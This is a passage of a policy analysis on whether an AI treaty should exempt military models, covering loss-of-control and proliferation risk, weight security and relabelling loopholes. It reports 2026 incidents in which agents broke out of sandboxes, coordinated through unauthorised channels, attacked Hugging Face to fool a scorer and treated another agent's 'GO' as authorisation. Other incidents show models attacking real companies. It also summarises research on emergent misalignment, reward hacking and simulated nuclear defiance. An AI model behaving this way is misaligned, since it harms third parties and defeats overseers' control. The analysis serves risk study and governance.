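Poor reporting is the main reason estimates of the military share are so uncertain. The usual figure, about 5.5 per cent of global emissions, comes from a 2022 estimate by two British groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory. They took the few armed forces that publish usable data, worked out emissions per member of personnel, and used personnel numbers to estimate emissions elsewhere. They then added emissions from fuel for aircraft, ships and vehicles, and from making weapons and other supplies. A small error in the data for a few Western forces therefore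 becomes a large one when applied to China or Russia, whose forces have different equipment and fly different amounts. The estimate leaves out emissions caused by fighting, such as those from burning oil depots and rebuilding cities.

Much of the 5.5 per cent comes from factories that make military equipment, which Kyoto never exempted, so the figure is not the size of Kyoto's gap, although people often cite it that way. It is consistent with the 1.4 per cent in the memo to Clinton, which covered one country and only the defence department's own emissions.

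The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. Paris did not require it to cut military emissions, so concern about its armed forces is very unlikely to have caused the withdrawal.

### Harms that add up and harms from a single source

Kyoto is a better guide to whether an exemption can win participation than to how much harm exempting military AI would do. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a fighter jet warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station. If armed forces account for 1 per cent of emissions and nobody limits them, the treaty misses about 1 per cent of the problem, and governments can make up the difference by cutting a little more elsewhere. A gap of 5.5 per cent would be serious but would not defeat the treaty. Clinton's advisers could therefore reasonably describe the effect on the national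 target as marginal.

With frontier AI, one model that escapes its operators' control, or one stolen set of weights, may be enough for a disaster, and extra care at other laboratories would not cancel it out. An agency that supervised 99 per cent of frontier models could not claim to have removed 99 per cent of the danger, since an unsupervised model might be the one that fails. Fewer exempt models would still be better, because each adds its own chance of disaster. But negotiators cannot judge the danger of an exemption from the small share of models it covers, as they could with emissions.

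Kyoto's reporting rule is a more useful precedent for an AI agency than its military exemption. Governments had to disclose the emissions that the treaty did not limit, and an AI treaty could likewise require states to report the size and date of military training runs without capping them. The climate record suggests that armed forces would often report late, vaguely or not at all. Outsiders can roughly check emissions reports against fuel sales, and could check AI reports against sales of advanced chips, but neither check would show whether the model on a military cluster was under control.

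## Does loss-of-control risk depend on military or civilian purpose?

Leaving a military model uninspected is dangerous only if it can go wrong in the way a civilian one can. Supporters of full coverage claim that two models of equal capability, trained by the same methods, carry the same risk of loss of control, whoever ordered them.

The claim that loss-of-control risk does not depend on a model's purpose rests on how models are made. Training is automated, so nobody can set a model's goals by hand. Scher and colleagues argue that current methods do not produce agents that people could safely trust with great power, and that developers have yet to solve much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its rules. No defence ministry has shown that it has better methods. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, expect military AI to have the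 same weaknesses as any other AI system.

If "the same methods" includes the training data, the tests and the computers around the model, the claim is true almost by definition, because the two models then differ only in who commissioned them. But an exemption would cover real military programmes, which might differ from civilian ones in all of these respects. The comparison therefore depends on how much a military purpose changes them, and whether those changes raise or lower the risk.

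Loss-of-control risk has three parts: the chance that a model acts against its operators' intentions, the chance that they fail to notice or stop it in time, and the damage it does meanwhile. A model's military or civilian purpose can affect each part separately. Connecting a model to missiles increases the possible damage without making the model more likely to act against its operators' intentions. A better alarm system helps operators stop a model but does not change how it behaves.

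### Where purpose enters

Military or civilian purpose matters least during pre-training, the first stage of development, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a vast body of text. An army that wants a general-purpose model needs the same books, web pages and computer code as a company, and its secret files would make up a tiny share of the training data. The army could leave out the material on safe conduct that OpenAI adds at this stage to discourage destructive or unauthorised actions, though OpenAI gives no figure for how much that material helps.

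Purpose has more influence during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The customer can choose the tasks, decide what counts as success and specify which requests the model should refuse. A bank might reward accurate accounts, while a cyber command might reward successful break-ins.

Purpose affects what testers look for and who sees the results, but it has less effect on how they test. Companies already switch off some safeguards to find out how well a model can attack computer systems, and a cyber command would do the same.

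Once a model is in use, its purpose largely determines which tools and networks it can reach and who monitors it. The conditions a model runs under can greatly affect its behavior. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tested how often a model would attack computers outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get. Two operators can therefore face very different loss-of-control risks even with the same weights.

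### The incidents of 2026

The clearest evidence that a model can escape its limits without any military purpose comes from OpenAI's training runs. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get online by breaking into an internal service that supplied it with software packages. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach, so it left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

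The scoring sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a high score. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack and found that this kind of probing had become more frequent as the run went on.

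The attack took place during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working break-in. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

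The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness, but many of the tasks could not be solved that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four habits: cheating for a higher score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating through unauthorised channels, and adopting goals from other agents. Military training could produce all four. An intelligence service might easily ask a model to locate a submarine from data that do not contain the answer.

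This evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their findings. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the records.

The incident also came closer to the second half of the definition of loss of control than it first appears. On 5 July OpenAI's staff took the compromised service offline, but within three days the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Staff did not trace suspicious activity to the test until 19 July. They then regained control, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. The company calls the incident a "warning shot".

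Anthropic's incidents involved less ingenuity. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the test required them to attack a target.

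Three different Claude models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
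- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That is fair for the runs in which a model had good reason to think everything it met was part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had already identified a real company in its reasoning. The three models had the same developer and the same kind of task, so the differences between them cannot come from a military or civilian purpose. But Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

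Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that had also been Anthropic's partner, ran the tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage and did not act against its training, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta also disclosed a breach, but said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

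All these models belonged to companies, so a model does not need a military purpose to break out of its limits. But these cases do not show that military models are equally prone to do so. No defence ministry has published a review like Anthropic's, perhaps because nothing happened, nobody looked or the results are secret. Most of the breaches happened during hacking tests, which resemble the work of a military cyber unit more than that of an office assistant. A critic of military AI could therefore argue that offensive work causes the danger, but the spreadsheet and protein database cases show that breaches can happen without it.

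### Narrow training and wider misbehaviour

If a customer's tasks can change how a model behaves elsewhere, then purpose affects the first part of the risk, the chance that a model acts against its operators' intentions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found such an effect after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

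A second version of the experiment matters more for armed forces. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as a computer security class. The wider misbehaviour did not appear, so the code itself was not the cause. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harmed the person it was helping.

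Training on entirely civilian subject matter can also produce misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned.

Learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating,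 but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

These results do not show that training a model to attack will make it turn on its owners. A cyber command that asks for an attack resembles the computer security class, because the person giving the instruction knows what the code is for. But intelligence work often involves deceiving whoever receives the product. An agency might want a model to write software with a hidden security flaw for a foreign ministry to install. Training examples that include the officer's order would resemble the harmless version of the experiment, while examples that contain only the conversation with the victim would closely resemble the harmful one. The effect may therefore depend on how engineers write the examples, which neither a declared purpose nor a budget line would reveal.

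Developers may be able to repair the damage with little extra training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored a model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. But someone first has to find the problem by testing the model on questions outside its speciality. A unit that tests a hacking model only on hacking would miss it.

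None of these experiments used military tasks, and most measured answers to questions rather than attempts to escape. They show that a narrow purpose can change a model's wider conduct, but not how often military training would do so or whether it would do so more often than commercial training.

### What a military setting might add or remove

The table lists features of a military programme that could change the risk, with the kind of evidence behind each.

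| Feature | Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and no outside review | People notice a problem later | Indirect: in 2026, one disclosure led to others |
| Haste | Developers skip or shorten tests | Historical analogy; companies hurry too |
| Fewer refusals | The model loses a restraint | Mixed |
| Access to weapons and military networks | More damage | Military plans, but no known incident |
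| Isolated networks | Outsiders are safer | Failures of companies' isolation; little on classified networks |
| Testing discipline | Testers find more problems before use | No public results for frontier models |
| Chains of command | Someone stops the system sooner | No direct evidence |

Of the features that could raise the risk, secrecy has the best evidence behind it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found incidents dating back to April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. A secret military programme could learn from such announcements and search its own records, but it could not start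 a similar chain of discoveries without revealing itself.

Companies also keep secrets. Google's incidents became public about four months later, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, and ETV Bharat reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months and require deep access. OpenAI allowed a narrower inquiry lasting six days. A defence ministry could give reviewers with security clearances more time and access than OpenAI did, but they would not be independent if they answered to the head of the project.

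There is less evidence about haste. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package service, so commercial pressure may be enough to cause a quick restart. After the attack, the company delayed its largest planned training run. A ministry at war might find it harder to delay, particularly if it believed the enemy was still training, but no public case shows what it would do.

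A military model would have to accept requests that a commercial one refuses. Those refusals are a restraint, though the July attack suggests a weak one. Some agents that came across the plan declined to take part, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Betley and colleagues compared their model with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. That model complied more often but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions. Willingness to help with an attack is therefore different from a tendency to act against the person in charge.

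Access to weapons and networks mainly affects the third part of the risk, the damage. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American defence department strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the armed services. The strategy relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and part of it is to integrate with nuclear command, control and communications. A model that misbehaved there could do far more harm than one that misbehaved while handling a shop's customer service. This is a reason for stricter checks on some military systems, even if they are no more likely to disobey than civilian ones.

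Supporters of an exemption can reply that the armed forces keep their most sensitive computers off the internet. A network with no physical link to outside networks is much better protected than OpenAI's test environment, which relied on a shared service that could go online. But isolation protects outsiders better than it protects the owner. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned to the company's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster. Agents on an isolated military network would be within reach of the systems the military most wanted to protect.

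Classified networks may also be less secure than their owners hope. General Joshua Rudd, who heads the US National Security Agency, reportedly said that Anthropic's model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". The quotation comes second-hand from Andrea Miotti in the online magazine Persuasion. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns to ban superintelligence. The quotation does not include the conditions, such as whether the model started inside the networks. If it is accurate, it is strong evidence against relying on isolation alone.

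Armed forces also rehearse more than most companies do, which could help them find faults. But a model trained in simulated battles may find it hard to tell when a battle is real. In a company test, Mythos 5 treated the real internet as an exercise and put a malicious package online, where it stayed for about an hour. A military model that mistook a live network for a war game could attack a foreign government while its written reasoning described a drill.

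A military chain of command might have helped OpenAI's staff. One internal team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not learn how significant this was. On 27 June the staff on duty investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue. A military unit with standing orders to report such events might have stopped the agents weeks earlier, or its reports might have moved up the ranks just as slowly.

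A chain of command also does little good if the AI agents in it accept orders from anyone. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the task did not permit it. When another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Soldiers learn to check who has the authority to give an order, and OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A military system that rewarded prompt obedience would need to be able to check authority even more than a commercial system would.

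Armed forces also have a strong interest in weapons that obey them. Miotti goes further and argues that no country benefits if anyone, itself included, builds AI that could overpower governments. These interests may well make generals cautious, but they do not guarantee control. OpenAI also had strong reasons to keep its agents off another company's servers, and it failed to do so.

### Escalation and unlawful targeting

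Critics also associate military AI with two dangers that do depend on military use: escalation, in which a conflict becomes more violent or spreads, and unlawful targeting, in which armed forces attack people or places that the laws of war protect. Neither is the same as loss of control, because both can occur when a system does exactly what its operators want. For example, a drone that obeys a commander's order to bomb a hospital is under control, and the commander has committed the crime.

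Research on escalation does not always separate bad judgement from disobedience. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played military or foreign policy leaders. The models could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence. But the researchers had given the models those options, so the results suggest bad judgement more than disobedience. An army could avoid much of this danger by not asking a model to make such decisions.

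Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models and found something closer to loss of control. Some defied a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and deceived people without being told to. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. The underlying failure was the same as in OpenAI's training runs, where agents went beyond what their operators allowed, but the military setting made the imagined consequences much worse.

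Loss of control could also cause escalation. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI could then call and explain. If the agents had come from a military laboratory and entered another country's systems, that country's government could reasonably have concluded that a state had attacked it. Jiang's proposed hotline would help, provided the laboratory had noticed that its agents were loose.

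To judge the risk of losing control of a military model, an agency would have to know whether the model stays within its permissions, whether its operators can detect a breach, and whether they can shut the model down. It would not have to approve targets or decide when a state may use force. Governments already address those questions through the laws of war and separate talks on autonomous weapons. The objection to foreign officials reviewing military targets is therefore a weak reason to exempt military models from every check on control.

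### How much of the claim holds

The evidence supports the claim that loss-of-control risk has the same causes in military and civilian models. Training can reward unwanted behaviour in any laboratory, and the first signs of this at OpenAI came from tasks unrelated to war. No known method of building a model for a defence ministry removes the problem. Nobody has shown that military officers are more responsible than company engineers, so a government that exempted military models for that reason would be relying on an unproven assumption.

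The claim that military and civilian models carry equal risk is too strong. OpenAI's test after the attack found a hundredfold difference between two settings, and the fine-tuning experiments show that the way engineers present a task can change a model's general behaviour. Purpose influences both the setting and the way tasks are presented, so the total risk of a military model could be higher or lower than that of a civilian model with the same capability. Connecting a model to weapons probably increases the possible damage, and secrecy probably delays the discovery of problems. It is unknown whether better isolation and discipline would make up for this, because armed forces have published almost nothing that would allow a comparison.

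This uncertainty also affects commercial models that armed forces adapt for their own networks. An agency's tests of the original model with the company's safeguards would show roughly what the adapted version can do, but not how often it breaks its limits. Measuring that would require tests in the new setting, by either international inspectors or the government's own reviewers.

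## Does proliferation risk depend on whom a model was trained for?

The customer a model was trained for could affect how likely the model is to spread, because a company and a defence ministry keep their models in different places, employ different people and respond to different pressures. Supporters of full coverage are right that, once stolen, a model's weights work equally well wherever they came from.

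A dangerous model can spread to more states or groups in four ways. Someone can steal the weights, the owner can give them to an ally, the owner can publish the model or reuse it in a civilian product, and the people who built it can take their methods elsewhere. A model trained for the military is much less likely to be published and more likely to be given to an ally. The effect on theft is harder to judge, because theft depends on how well a laboratory guards its weights and how many people try to steal them.

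### How well laboratories guard model weights

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND based partly on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

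| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
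| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how much data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

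*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary that followed a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. *Security*, an undated talk by the lead author of a draft SL5 standard, puts most laboratories slightly lower, finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. The speaker added that nobody had said this publicly. Both estimates are individual judgements, not audits, but on either one a company cannot count on keeping out a determined foreign intelligence service. Attackers are also getting faster. The commentary reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

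The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out better protection, designed for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The facility it describes has no connection to outside networks and follows the American rules for buildings that hold classified intelligence. The standard leaves open whether companies can vet their own staff well enough, or whether only a government can. A commercial laboratory with the best protection would therefore look much like a military one.

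### Theft from a military programme

Military programmes may leak less because a defence ministry can run its model on an isolated network with no public access. A company earns money by connecting its model to the internet, and RAND concluded that off-the-shelf products cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Limits on outgoing data are also more useful when a model has fewer users. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and each user needs ten kilobytes of text a day, or roughly 1,600 words. A company with 100 million users must let a terabyte out every day, so a thief who controlled that channel could take the whole model in two days. A military unit with 10,000 users needs 100 megabytes a day, and the same theft would take nearly 55 years. These figures are illustrative, and some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be ineffective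 or too disruptive. But the disruption should be smaller for an organisation with few users.

The opposing argument is that a military model attracts more thieves. Foreign intelligence services always have reasons to break into armed forces, and a model tuned for war may reveal its owner's targets. The extra attempts can cancel out the benefit of better protection. If each attempt on a company has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A military laboratory that cuts the chance per attempt to 1 per cent faces almost the same overall risk if it attracts 100 independent attempts.

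Nobody outside the intelligence services knows the real numbers, but a fivefold difference seems unlikely while companies have the best models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a country that stole a frontier company's weights could erase years of another country's technological lead, so spies have good reason to target companies. If two models are equally capable and each has a single owner, the one in isolated military custody is probably less likely to be stolen.

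That advantage disappears if the armed forces buy a commercial model, as they mostly do. The copy on the classified network may be well guarded, but the company still has the original, and a thief will go for whichever is easier to reach. Restricting the most dangerous version of a model doesn't solve this. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with fewer, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that both share one underlying model. Some of Fable's safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous requests, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

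### State secrets that escaped

Governments have lost dangerous software despite using isolated networks and vetted staff. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered severe breaches after investing heavily in security. The best-known case began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started to publish hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Other attackers built it into WannaCry, which locked victims' files for ransom that May, and NotPetya, which destroyed data in June. RAND reports that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion.

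The CIA had a similar loss. WikiLeaks published a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in March 2017, and a jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of leaking them. He had passed the government's vetting, so background checks evidently don't eliminate the risk from insiders.

A leaked model would stay useful for longer than a leaked hacking tool, but it would be harder to steal. The Shadow Brokers published the hacking tool EternalBlue a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited, and the tool became less useful as people installed the patch. A model that can find new flaws would stay useful after its victims had patched the old ones. But hacking tools are small files that a thief can copy in moments, whereas terabytes of weights take longer to move, which gives guards more chance to notice.

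Comparing the public security records of companies and governments would probably make governments look more secure than they are. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a known theft from a military AI laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. The NSA chief's reported remark about how quickly Mythos broke into classified systems is another reason not to assume that such networks are safe.

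### Gifts to allies

Armed forces routinely share weapons and intelligence with allies, so a military model is more likely than a commercial one to spread by deliberate transfer. A company's foreign customers normally send questions to its servers and never receive the weights. An allied army that wanted the model on its own isolated network would need a copy of the weights and would have to guard it with its own staff and equipment.

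Sharing has already led to leaks from companies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given copies to selected researchers, and Mistral had given them to selected early customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company opened it to a small number of organisations. The group reportedly got to use the model, which is less serious than getting its weights.

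A company that wants to send model weights abroad may need its government's permission, but when a defence ministry wants to share a model with an ally, the government that decides is also the one that wants the transfer. An agency with a broad military exemption would have no authority over the transfer. The recipient might be an agency member with a perfect compliance record, since it would not have trained any model that it had to report.

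The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a way to narrow this gap. Article I forbids the five recognized nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, even though their arsenals are not subject to inspection. An AI treaty could likewise exempt military laboratories from inspection but ban them from transferring the weights of models above a set capability. This ban would be hard to verify because allied armies could exchange a file unnoticed.

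### Publication and reuse

Civilian models are much more likely than military ones to spread through publication. Many companies release their weights publicly, partly to win users. RUSI notes that the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national programme builds on them, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies is pointless, according to RAND. A defence ministry has little reason to give its best model to its enemies, so exempting military models would hardly add to this kind of proliferation.

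Reuse outside the military is a smaller risk. A ministry that has spent billions on a model may want police forces or hospitals to benefit from it, and a contractor may want to sell a version. The military model may accept requests that a commercial model refuses, so its developers would have to restore the refusals and test them before releasing it to the public. Each new customer would also be another place from which the model could be stolen.

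### Staff and methods

The techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that some can leak through a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival with this knowledge still has to pay for training, unlike a thief with the weights. But it may need less computing power than before, and if its training run falls below a threshold, an agency may never hear of it.

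Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At the highest levels of protection, they expect isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Military laboratories can impose these measures more easily than companies that compete for engineers. But the laboratories' engineers often bring methods from the companies where they used to work, and classifying the military version of a technique does little to protect it if a company's former employees already know it.

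Nuclear know-how has leaked from both military and civilian institutions. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British officials had cleared for secret work, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb while working at the military laboratory at Los Alamos. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his employer, a Dutch contractor to a civilian uranium enrichment company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Military vetting probably makes such leaks rarer, but a single well-placed person can still cause one.

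### A commercial model as a security asset

The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 combined civilian and military custody, although comparisons between the two assume that each model has only one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required a licence for any foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees inside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

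One of Lutnick's legal grounds was a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls his use of that rule for a worldwide ban unprecedented. It adds that the department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

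The two sides also disagreed about the danger. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic says the report came from Amazon researchers and concerned Fable 5, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for both models.

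For 18 days, the US government had treated Anthropic's models as a national security asset without buying them or moving them to a classified site. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Pentagon had meanwhile blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier, treating it as a danger to the armed forces while another part of the government kept the company's models from foreigners.

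Lutnick's order controlled who could use the models but, as Mayer Brown describes it, did not require Anthropic to guard the weights more closely, so a foreign spy could have stolen them about as easily after the order as before. The episode still weakens the argument that secrecy requires an exemption, because a government can impose security rules on a model that remains commercial. But a government could also cite the episode to argue that such a model belongs under the exemption, which would allow relabelling.

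### Programmes that lead others to start their own

Proliferation can also happen without anyone copying a model. If one state's military AI programme is exempt from international limits and inspection, other states have a reason to start their own. Their officials know the programme exists but can only guess what it is building, so they may plan for the worst. A limit on everyone's training would reassure them. Each new programme would add its own risk of theft, transfer and loss of control.

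Secrecy helped prompt a rival bomb project in the 1940s. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He inferred that a secret bomb project was under way and urged Stalin to start one. Spies had also reported signs of a bomb project, so Flerov's inference was only part of the reason the Soviet project began within a year.

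The evidence from AI is weaker and concerns a different motive. RUSI argues that the June restrictions strengthened the push for national models because American allies saw that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. It cites the European Commission's plans for home-grown AI tools and more computing infrastructure, and projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America. But Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT in February, four months before the restrictions, and the Commission's plans must also have taken months to prepare, so the restrictions may have encouraged such projects but did not start them.

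RUSI also describes governments that fear dependence on American companies, but gives no example of a government that began developing a model because a rival's armed forces had one. No agency exists yet, so no government has had an exemption to react to. The United States and China would probably build military AI whatever a treaty allowed, so imitation matters more for states such as France or India, which might otherwise rely on commercial models.

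An exemption also would not keep a large programme hidden. Andrea Miotti notes in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to track construction of an AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Rival governments could do the same with a military site. They would see its size and power supply but not learn what was being trained there, which is the kind of partial knowledge that alarmed Flerov.

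## How an exemption could become the main loophole

A military exemption would affect civilian projects too, because a company or ministry that disliked the agency's rules could declare a civilian project military, move engineers and chips into an exempt programme, or hide a forbidden training run on a military site. No international limit on AI training exists yet, so there are no past cases of evasion to study. The concern is based on incentives and on how little computing power a violation would need.

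### Relabelling a civilian project

Suppose the agency forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP and a company wants to train a model with three times that much compute. The company offers its defence ministry a version for intelligence analysts. The ministry signs a contract and declares the run military. The company then trains the model with the staff and computers it would have used anyway, and the agency has no right to see the code, monitor the run or test the result.

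The company now owns a model that it could not have trained under the civilian rules, and it needs a way to profit from it. If the exemption ends when the model goes on sale, the agency can block the sale. But the company can still use the model internally to write software or help with research. It can also distil the model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. The smaller model's training could stay under the limit, so the company could sell much of what it had gained without selling the exempt model.

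A company cannot use the exemption alone, because only a state can declare a project military. A ministry might agree to do so because it wants the model itself, or because it wants to keep a national company ahead of foreign rivals. The declaration could be truthful, since a general-purpose model is useful to analysts.

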